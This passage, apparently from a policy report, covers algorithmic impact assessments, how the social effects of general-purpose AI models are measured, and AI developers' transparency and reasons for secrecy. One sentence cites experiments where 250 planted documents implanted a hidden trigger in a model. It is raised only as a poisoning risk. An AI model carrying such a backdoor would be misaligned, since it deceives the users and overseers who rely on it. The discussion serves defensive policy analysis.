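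Amsterdam had also consulted a council that included welfare recipients. The council opposed the model, but the city went ahead with the pilot, so the measurements rather than the objections seem to have decided the outcome. A department that had only filled in a questionnaire would have recorded the corrected bias as a successful mitigation. This is one case, and the city had unusually strong political reasons for caution, because the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud.

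San José, California, ran a pilot that used computer vision software to detect potholes and illegal dumping, as well as tents and vehicles that people were living in. Data & Society's *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* describes how the research institute worked with the city's privacy office on an assessment process that would let community groups respond to the pilot and influence its scope. Such groups might well have asked why the city was looking for tents at all. An assessor who checked only the software's accuracy would have no reason to ask this.

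In 2022, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, designed an impact assessment process with the NHS AI Lab, part of England's health service. Companies and researchers who wanted to train AI on a national collection of medical images would first write their own assessment, then discuss it with patients and members of the public. A committee would consider the results before deciding whether to grant access to the images, so an applicant who did the assessment badly might not get them. The 2022 report set out a plan for a trial, so it couldn't show whether the process led to better decisions.

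*Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems* (Riehle, 2026) reports that the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights has interviewed developers, vendors and users of AI in areas such as policing, migration and public benefits. Interviews can reveal what assessors find difficult. To learn whether assessments change decisions, researchers would have to compare similar projects with and without an assessment, or at least follow projects from the first draft to launch or cancellation.

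### Who defines an impact

In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) argue that assessors construct an "impact" rather than discover it, so that they have something to evaluate, and that this impact can be very different from the harm people experience. For our tool, the department might define the impact as the average change in processing time, because it already records that. If the average falls from 30 days to 25, the assessors would report an improvement, even if 1,000 people now wait 90 days and some of them lose their homes.

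Assessors still have to measure something, because a department can't compare two designs without a common measure. Metcalf and colleagues accept that assessors need such constructs, and want the people who may be harmed to help keep them as close as possible to the actual harms. In our example, the department could report the longest waits alongside the average and ask claimants how long they could manage without a payment. A numerical score can also trigger duties automatically, whereas officials can easily ignore a thoughtful written assessment. The team responsible for the Canadian questionnaire calls it a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, and has revised it several times.

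### Who controls the assessment

Andrew Selbst, a law professor, made a different criticism in a 2021 article, *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*. A law that requires assessments relies on companies to investigate themselves honestly, but companies want to make money and avoid liability. A frank description of a likely harm could be used against the company in court, so its lawyers have reason to keep the description vague. Over time, staff may treat completing the form as the goal.

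Selbst still favours requiring assessments, both to make developers think about harm early and to give policymakers documents they can learn from. He expects companies to resist the first purpose, at least in the short term, but thinks the second can succeed even if they comply only partly. This is a reasonable defence as long as policymakers can read the documents. It works fairly well for Canada's published results and for EU assessments that go to an authority, but poorly for a private company that follows ISO/IEC 42005 and does not share the result.

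Government departments face less market pressure than companies do, but they also assess their own plans, and a minister may already have announced the project. Under the Canadian scoring rules, a team whose project is just above the line between two levels also has an incentive to find a few more mitigation points, because it can then avoid needing a senior official's approval.

### Whether anyone asks the people affected

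Consultation is worth at most 10 of the 77 mitigation points in the Canadian questionnaire. A department that scored zero on consultation could still earn 67 points elsewhere, five more than it needs for the full deduction. Article 27 doesn't require European organisations to consult anyone. The Act's preamble says only that they could involve representatives of affected groups where appropriate.

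Organisations have some good reasons to hesitate before consulting claimants. Consultation takes time, and the people who come to a meeting may not be typical of benefit claimants. Claimants may also be reluctant to criticise an agency that controls their income, and few of them can judge how a ranking model works. But they don't need to understand the model to know that a letter asking for more documents takes three weeks to reach them, or that nobody answers the telephone. Officials could learn this with little effort before launch, and they are unlikely to find it in the training data.

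Consultation also doesn't guarantee influence, as the welfare recipients in Amsterdam discovered. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* treats public consultation as one of ten components of an assessment, alongside others such as public access to the results and redress for people who are harmed. A claimant might reasonably care more about redress than about a workshop. Neither consultation nor redress would help much with harms that no single department causes, such as those that arise when many organisations depend on the same model.

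## How are the society-wide effects of general-purpose models assessed?

A department that assesses a benefits tool knows what the tool is for, who claims benefits and how long claims took before the tool was introduced. The developer of a general-purpose model lacks this information. One customer may use the model to rank CVs and another for companionship, and the developer can't list everyone these uses affect.

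Effects also build up across organisations. Suppose 1,000 employers each use a chatbot for some of their junior staff's work, and each hires one fewer trainee. No employer's impact assessment would report a serious harm, yet 1,000 young people would miss out on a job. If the employers use models from several developers, no developer would see the whole effect either.

The hardest problem is finding a comparison group. Researchers can compare patients who took a drug with similar patients who didn't, but they can't withhold chatbots from half a country. They can give an AI tool to randomly chosen employees of one company and measure how fast those employees work, but that won't show what happens to hiring once every competitor has the tool too. People who don't use AI are an imperfect comparison group because it can affect them as well. For example, an illustrator who has never used an image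 generator may still lose customers to one.

Assessors rely on partial evidence from tests of the model, developers' records of how people use it, and statistics on outcomes such as employment.

### Testing the model itself

To test for bias, an evaluator might ask a model for job references for pairs of applicants who differ only in their names, then compare the results. For harmful content, the evaluator sends a fixed set of prompts and counts the replies that contain material such as hate speech. To test privacy, the evaluator tries to make the model reproduce personal details, much as researchers try to make models reproduce novels.

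Outsiders can run most of these tests without the developer's help and repeat them on each new model. The results show the model's tendencies but don't measure their effects on society. If a model writes slightly weaker references for women, the number of women who miss out on a job because of this depends on how many employers read such references and how much weight they give them.

Energy use is mostly simple to calculate, but the inputs are private. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 chips that draw 700 watts each for 90 days. The chips use about 15,100 megawatt-hours, and if cooling and other equipment add 20%, the total is about 18,100. Generating that much electricity emits about 900 tonnes of carbon dioxide on a grid that emits 50 grams per kilowatt-hour, and about 12,700 tonnes on one that emits 700 grams. An outsider who doesn't know the number of chips, the length of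 the run or the location of the data centre can only guess. Training is only part of the total, because the model also uses energy every time it answers.

### Who reports which effects

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examines 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 248 later sources. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties, 17 from developers, and 20 contained developers' results for both their own and other companies' models.

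The researchers scored each report from 0 to 3 on seven kinds of impact. A report scored 0 if it contained no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention such as "we check for bias", 2 for a concrete result but little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result and put it in context. For environmental and financial costs, they gave credit for information about hardware or resource use. The table shows how many release reports had nothing on each kind of impact, and how many third-party evaluations the researchers found. One source can contain many evaluations.

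| Kind of impact | Release reports with nothing on it | Third-party evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance for different groups | 65% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and content moderators | 92% | 0 |

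Developers' own reporting on bias averaged 0.77, and third parties' averaged 2.64. The way the researchers collected studies somewhat inflates this gap. They found third-party studies by searching for evaluations of each impact, so studies that ignored bias were left out, while release reports that ignored it scored 0. By the study's figures, release reports that covered bias at all averaged about 2.1, so developers' main failing on bias is that most of them report nothing.

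Scores vary widely between companies. Google averaged 1.30 across the seven subjects, Meta 1.18, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51, while xAI scored 0 on all seven. Meta's average for environmental costs was 2.75, so a large company can evidently publish this information.

Environmental reporting has declined the most. Its average score fell from 1.7 for models released in 2022 to about 0.6 in 2023 and 2024, and to 0.2 in the first three quarters of 2025. The average score for bias fell from 0.9 in 2022 to 0.6 in 2025. Newcomers that publish little could explain part of the decline, but established companies also cut back. Meta, for example, described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for the latest one in the study. The average score across all subjects rebounded from 0.28 to 0.66 in the third quarter of 2025, but that quarter had only 11 models, and reporting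 on the environment and labour did not recover.

#### What developers said in interviews

In September 2025 the researchers interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that develop models. One said that companies run evaluations if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." The same person said that, in the current political climate, bias was "something we downplay". Another called the environment "a touchy subject" that companies stay silent about to avoid looking bad. Sensitive content gets more attention because it is easier to measure and because an offensive reply can embarrass a company and its customers.

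Some of the gaps in reporting have practical causes. Interviewees described a lack of good methods for evaluating most social impacts and a lack of staff to do the work. A developer that rents computing may not know where its model runs, because some providers won't disclose a data centre's zip code. These explanations fit the scores, but ten interviews, mostly in Europe and North America, can't show how common each reason is.

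Reuel and colleagues conclude that outsiders test bias, harmful content and unequal performance more thoroughly than developers do, but that only developers have reliable facts about costs, infrastructure and the people who label data. An outside researcher can send a model 10,000 prompts about women and men, but cannot learn from its answers how much a labeller earned or how many violent images a moderator had to look at. This is probably why the study found no third-party evaluations of labour. Requiring developers to disclose the facts only they have would therefore do more good than simply requiring more bias tests from them.

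The scores measure how much detail a report contains, not whether its method is sound, so a bad test that is fully described can score 3. Third parties concentrate on popular American and Chinese models. The search ended in October 2025, and newer system cards may be better or worse. Some of the researchers disclosed that they had worked on models or evaluations in the sample.

### Developers' records of how people use their models

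Developers keep logs that show what people ask a model to do, which tests can't show. For its Economic Index, Anthropic matches conversations with Claude to tasks in O*NET, an American database that describes occupations by their tasks. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) explains that Anthropic also classifies use as "automative", where the model does a person's work, or "augmentative", where it helps the person do it. Asking for a finished translation would probably count as automation, while asking why one's own translation sounds awkward would count as augmentation.

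To protect privacy, Anthropic developed a system called Clio. A Claude model first summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. A program then groups similar summaries, and the model gives each group a title. The system discards groups that come from too few people, so analysts can see, for example, that many users ask for help with tax forms, but not who those users are.

OpenAI took a similar approach in *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study with outside economists. Software removed personal information from users' messages, and automated classifiers then labelled them by subject and purpose. The researchers did not read the messages. They checked the classifiers by comparing their labels with human judgements on a public collection of chatbot conversations. They found that the share of messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% in about a year. The study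 covered only consumer accounts, so it would have missed much of what companies do with the model.

Outsiders can't repeat either analysis because they can't see the logs. They have to trust the company's choice of sample, its categories and the accuracy of its classifier. Accuracy matters most for rare behaviour. Suppose 1% of conversations show signs that the user depends heavily on the chatbot. A classifier that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the others would flag 2.9% of all conversations, almost three times the true share. A company could correct for this if it knew the classifier's error rates, but outsiders can't measure those rates without reading the conversations.

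Changes in what an index covers can look like changes in how people use AI. The Anthropic index of March 2025 covered only people using Claude's own app, whereas later releases also cover requests that other companies' software sends to the model. That software is more likely than a person using the app to hand over a whole task, so automation could appear to rise even if no one changed how they worked.

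A log also ends when the conversation does. If a restaurant owner asks a model to translate a menu, the log won't show whether she would otherwise have paid a translator or left the menu in one language, and no log will record the effect on a translator who lost the job.

### Young workers' jobs

Researchers have to use employment data to find out whether AI is affecting the jobs of workers such as translators. Many combine records of who works in each occupation with a measure of how much of its work AI could do or already does. If AI is replacing workers, employment should fall more in occupations that are more exposed to AI, such as customer service, than in others. Studies of young workers in three countries have produced different results.

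Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records from ADP, which runs payroll for other firms. Their main sample covers firms that appear in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. The gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs.

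*Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. Fewer contracts have also ended, and total employment does not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the fall in hiring of young people at 75,000 permanent contracts a year.

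Statistics Canada found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased departures, for young workers or anyone else. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports that the agency used labour force surveys from January 2006 to August 2026, and that most rates were within their historical range or continued an earlier trend.

| | United States | France | Canada |
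|---|---|---|---|
| Young workers' ages | 22–25 | 21–29 | 15–29 |
| Main measure | Number employed | New permanent contracts | Monthly hiring and separation rates |
| Main comparison | More and less exposed occupations | More and less exposed occupations; firms with and without intensive AI use | Earlier years; jobs with different exposure to AI |
| Result | 19% gap | Larger fall in exposed occupations | No broad evidence of an effect |

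#### Why the results can differ

The studies measure different things. If a company hires ten fewer people and ten fewer leave, a study of hiring will find a change and a study of headcount won't. This may be roughly what happened in France. Headcount also accumulates past changes, so a small drop in hiring that lasts three years can leave a large gap in employment.

Canada's figures show how much depends on the comparison group. In jobs with low exposure to AI, the hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% in the six months before November 2022 to 3.3% in the six months before August 2026. In jobs where AI could more easily replace people, it fell from 3.2% to 3%. The larger fall in low-exposure jobs is more likely to reflect some other problem in those jobs than a benefit from AI. Treating them as a measure of what would have happened without AI would therefore imply that AI helped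 young Canadians get hired. Royer and Tapp (2026), in *The Weakest Link*, find that the weakness in Canada's youth job market is concentrated among teenagers, whose unemployment rate passed 20% by mid-2026. Teenagers often work in shops and restaurants, which have little exposure to AI. The Canadian age band includes them, unlike the American and French ones.

Some Canadian evidence points the other way. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed workers have had more difficulty finding jobs in occupations highly exposed to AI, although people in those occupations have not lost or left jobs more often than others. Its comparison starts in 2019, before ChatGPT, so AI can't be the only explanation.

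The American comparison could exaggerate the effect. For example, two groups of occupations might each have 100 young workers. If five people who would have become programmers take jobs in the less exposed group instead, the groups have 95 and 105 workers, a gap of 9.5%, although everyone has a job. The ADP sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a smaller gap in national surveys. The gap shrinks when they account for how much education each occupation requires. This might mean that AI isn't the cause, or that AI mainly affects jobs for graduates.

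The evidence counts against some other explanations. The gap remains without technology firms and computer occupations, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, which makes a general slump in those occupations less likely. The declines are also concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks. That last finding relies on the Anthropic index, so this outside study depends partly on a developer's classification of its own logs.

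Evidence from other countries is mixed. Researchers at Örebro University in Sweden attribute the fall in job advertisements mainly to a weak economy, but also find that young people have more trouble entering occupations that use AI. Norway should be a good place to detect an effect, because 35% of its workers used generative AI at work in 2025, against an EU average of 15%. According to Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026), researchers there tried three methods and found no evidence that AI makes young workers particularly vulnerable. The OECD's *Young people, labour markets and AI* (2026) notes that young people's prospects were already worsening before ChatGPT.

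Together, the studies make it unlikely that mass job losses had occurred by mid-2026, but they give reasonable grounds for concern about entry-level hiring in some countries. They don't establish how much of the hiring problem AI caused. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, not causal.

Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't can also be misleading. Growing firms may be more likely to adopt AI, which would make AI look good for jobs. Other firms may stop hiring because they expect to use AI, before they have adopted it. A firm without AI may cut staff because it is losing business to one that has it, and those job losses would then count in AI's favour. Researchers also often lack good records of which firms use AI and for what.

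### Effects that current assessments miss

No existing assessment covers dependence on AI, loss of skills or concentration of power well. Reuel and colleagues left society-wide effects such as inequality and concentrated authority out of their study because these depend on how people deploy a model. Brundage and colleagues also left structural effects out of their proposal for frontier audits, so even an audit at the highest assurance level would not cover them.

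To study dependence, researchers would need to follow the same people over time and, with their consent, link the logs to information about their sleep, friendships and work. They can't tell from logs alone whether a chatbot made someone lonely or the person was lonely already. Developers could provide a comparison group by introducing a more companionable version to a random half of consenting users a few months before the rest. Researchers would learn more from this than from usage figures, but only about one feature over a few months. They would learn much less about the effect of growing up with chatbots.

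To measure whether people lose skills by using AI, researchers need to test them without it repeatedly over several years. A programmer who works faster with a model may be getting worse at finding errors alone, and her output would not show this until the model failed. Researchers also need a measurement from before she started using AI. In many occupations it is already too late to collect one, although old results from professional examinations might serve as a rough substitute.

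Testing a model cannot detect concentration of power, because it depends on facts outside the model. Assessors would need to know which governments, hospitals and banks rely on which developer, how quickly they could switch, and who controls the computing power. Developers hold some of this information and their customers hold the rest, often under confidential contracts. A competition authority can usually demand such records during an investigation, but outside researchers depend on companies to share them voluntarily.

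## How much is public today, and what are the reasons for withholding the rest?

Outside researchers who study general-purpose models can work only with what companies publish or agree to share. Academics at Stanford and other American universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much companies publish ("foundation model" is another name for a general-purpose model). The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), covers 13 companies. The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in the previous edition.

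### How companies earn points

Wan and colleagues assess each company's flagship model on 100 yes-or-no indicators. 34 concern the resources used to build the model, such as data and computing; 30 concern the model and its release; and 36 concern its use. One indicator is whether the company names its five largest sources of licensed data. A company earns a point if its disclosure meets a written standard, with no half points. All points count equally, so publishing the terms of use earns as much credit as disclosing the size of the training data.

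The researchers asked 23 companies to report on themselves, and seven did. For six others, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers collected public information with the help of an AI agent. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then correct their answers or add to them, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
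|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | – | 32 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | – | 26 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | – | 14 |
| xAI | – | 14 |

Companies disclosed least about their training data and about what happens after release.

| Subject | Average score | Example |
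|---|---|---|
| Properties of the training data | 15% | Eight companies scored nothing |
| Usage | 25% | No company gave detailed statistics on how much people use its model |
| Computing | 26% | Only IBM and Writer disclosed the computing used in the final training run |
| Impact | 29% | Four companies scored nothing |
| How the company acquired its data | 31% | Only IBM named its sources of licensed data |
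| Risks | 32% | Four companies tested for risks before release and published the results at release |
| Acceptable use policy | 69% | Every company described permitted and prohibited uses |

Only five companies named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks, and only IBM published enough detail for others to repeat its risk tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers can't tell how much test questions in the training data inflated the scores.

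### Why the average fell

About 11 points of the 17-point fall came from a change in which companies were scored. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) scored 14 companies, nine of which also appear in the 2025 edition. The average for those nine fell by about six points, from 55 to 49. The five companies missing from the 2025 edition had averaged about 63, while the four newcomers averaged 21.5.

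The researchers also changed the indicators, keeping only nine as they were, adapting 36 and writing 55 new ones, many of them stricter. A company could once earn a point with a description of its model's abilities as vague as "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Some standards became easier to meet. For instance, a company that doesn't know its energy use can earn the point by naming the cloud provider that does. Without rescoring the 2024 reports on the new indicators, nobody can say how much of the remaining six points reflects a change in companies' behaviour.

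Some companies clearly became more secretive. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI named its computing provider. Neither company disclosed this information in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). This probably lowered some scores, since a company writing its own report can reveal things that no researcher could find. Companies that submitted reports averaged 54 points, and the others averaged 25.

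### What a score leaves out

A company earns a point by disclosing something specific, but the researchers score only the answers and don't inspect the data or computers behind them, so a point doesn't show that the disclosure is true. A true disclosure can also be of little use. The indicators on "impact" mostly concern facts such as the number of users and the largest business and government customers, so a company could get full marks there without reporting any harm. IBM's answers closely follow the format of the researchers' sample answers, which makes them easy to compare, but part of its score may reflect how well it filled in the form.

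Reviews from 2026 suggest that progress has been uneven. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* finds that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. Disclosure about agents is particularly thin. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four of 30 prominent agents had their own system cards at the end of 2025. Developers who release a model's weights don't necessarily disclose its training data either. None of the 16 notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) included the account of training data that the official definition of open-source AI requires. A new edition of the Index would probably show some improvement on data, because dozens of developers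 have since published EU summaries, though the largest companies' summaries mostly got middling or poor grades.

### The reasons companies give

Anthropic said it withheld information on 27 of the 100 indicators to protect its competitive advantage and intellectual property. Google declined to disclose information on 30 and sometimes explained why in more detail.

**Trade secrets.** Google argues that rivals could work out its approach if it published its computing figures alongside the model's size, its architecture and a summary of the data. This is plausible, and xAI makes a similar claim about its datasets in court. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) reply in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that a company loses little by publishing what its competitors already know. IBM earned every point for data, computing and other resources, so such disclosure is possible. But IBM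 put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at only $10 million, and a frontier developer probably has more valuable secrets to lose. Even so, the wages of data labellers seem unlikely to reveal a training method.

One reason to withhold information is that it could help competitors. This can harm the public as well as the company if it speeds up a race that leaves less time for safety work. Anthropic gave a version of this reason for redacting most of METR's best evidence. But the company deciding what is too dangerous to share also profits from keeping it secret. Some information should reach competitors, such as a better way to stop models from helping with weapons. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues expect verified disclosure to make companies compete on safety, but companies have not competed much on disclosure so far. Among the six companies scored in all three editions of the Index, Meta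 has fallen from first in 2023 to sixth, and OpenAI from second to fifth.

**Copyright and other legal risks.** Between the first two editions, the average score for access to training data fell from 20% to 7%. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues attribute this to the risk of liability for copyrighted, private or illegal material. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors shows that the risk is real. It helps explain the secrecy but doesn't fully justify it, because novelists can't enforce their rights if they don't know that a company copied their books. Companies have a better argument that, while the law is unsettled, the first to disclose will attract the lawsuits. Requiring every developer to disclose would largely remove that disadvantage. Liability may also discourage safety reporting. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability tests, which help sell their models, but only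 four published risk tests at release.

**Security and misuse.** Google warns that details of its training data could help attackers poison it. The experiments in which 250 planted documents were enough to implant a trigger support this concern, since an attacker who knows which sites a developer collects knows where to plant such documents. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues recommend publishing general information about risks, and giving companies time to fix a specific flaw before anyone publicises it. Eight of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Google, already describe how they protect their weights, so they evidently think a general description is safe.

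Reporting takes staff time, and one company declined to take part in the Index because its team was too busy. Some facts are also hard to obtain. Google points to the lack of a standard method for reporting environmental effects, and companies that sell to other businesses may not know how their customers use the model. But companies already collect much of the information for their own purposes, and governments can avoid asking for the same facts twice. Writer and AI21 Labs, both start-ups, came second and third in the Index, so a lack of staff or money is a poor excuse for much richer companies.

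### Keeping information from the public and from an auditor

Most of these reasons are much weaker when the reader is a regulator or an auditor bound to secrecy. Neither sells a competing model, so showing them trade secrets helps rivals only if the material leaks. That risk is serious because a regulator with files from every developer would be an attractive target for spies. A company can reduce it by having an auditor read the most sensitive material on the company's premises. Details of security flaws should be shared the same way, since an auditor can't check that a company has fixed a flaw without knowing what it was.

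Fear of copyright claims is a poor reason to withhold evidence from an authority that enforces the law, although a company can fairly ask the authority not to give that evidence to claimants without a court order. Confidentiality doesn't lower the cost of reporting, because the company has to compile the same information whoever reads it. A company that objects to the cost should ask for fewer questions.

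### Tiered disclosure and the list of crawled sites

Under tiered disclosure, a company publishes a summary, gives a regulator a fuller confidential file, and lets an auditor examine the most sensitive material on site. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) considers what companies should put in public documents and private reports about models they use internally. On-site examination may become more common, since California proposed independent monitors for AI labs in November 2026, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

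Suppose a developer has collected pages from 2 million websites. The EU's form requires it to publish only the top 10%, which doesn't help the owner of a small site further down. Publishing the full list would help her and would reveal less to rivals than it might seem, because the sites are public and the more valuable secret is how the developer filtered and weighted the pages. The stronger objection is data poisoning, since attackers could use the list to find neglected sites.

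A lookup service would avoid most of this problem. A site owner would prove that she controls her site, for example by placing a code on it, and the developer would tell her whether and when it had collected her pages. An attacker could look up only sites he already controlled, and he might well be able to see the crawler's visits in their logs anyway.

The regulator would get all 2 million names, with dates and the amount of text taken from each. It could check whether the developer had kept collecting from sites after they opted out, but it couldn't tell from the file whether the developer had left any sites out.

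An auditor on site could test whether the company's list of crawled sites is complete by drawing 1,000 crawled pages at random from the training data and checking whether each page's site is on the list. If every page passes, the auditor can be 95% confident that less than about 0.3% of the crawled pages come from undeclared sites, provided the company supplied the real data. The auditor could publish this result without naming any sites.

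Tiers work well for this list, but a list of sites wouldn't tell the novelist whether the developer had used her book. A company that decides which facts go in which tier can also hide the embarrassing ones from the public. Partnership on AI warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure, which can't by itself create public accountability. METR's redaction terms at Anthropic show that even an auditor working inside the company may be unable to publish the most important evidence.

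### Whether disclosure leads to accountability

Sceptics use the term "transparency washing" for disclosure that replaces real change. If they are right, we would expect companies to publish longer documents, mostly on harmless subjects, and change nothing else. Some evidence fits this prediction. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear authority to make decisions. Companies also disclose far more about the rules they set for users than about what users do. In New York, an employer can keep using a tool after publishing a bad impact ratio for it.

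Others think everything else depends on disclosure. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues accept that disclosure is often not enough, but argue that governments need it to buy AI sensibly, write good laws and decide where to enforce them. On this view, publishing facts should change companies' behaviour, at least when the facts are specific and somebody can act on them.

Face recognition provides some of the best evidence for this. A year after the Gender Shades study found large differences in accuracy between groups, researchers retested the same three companies and added two others. According to Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, the original three had considerably reduced the differences, while those at the two new companies were about as large as the first three's had been a year earlier. Five companies are a small sample, but the two new ones serve as a rough comparison group, which is rare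 in this field. However, outsiders produced and published these results, so they support independent testing more than company disclosure.

Outsiders can sometimes find out what developers used as training data even when the developers don't disclose it. Lawsuits revealed that developers had downloaded pirated books, but the authors who sued already suspected particular companies.
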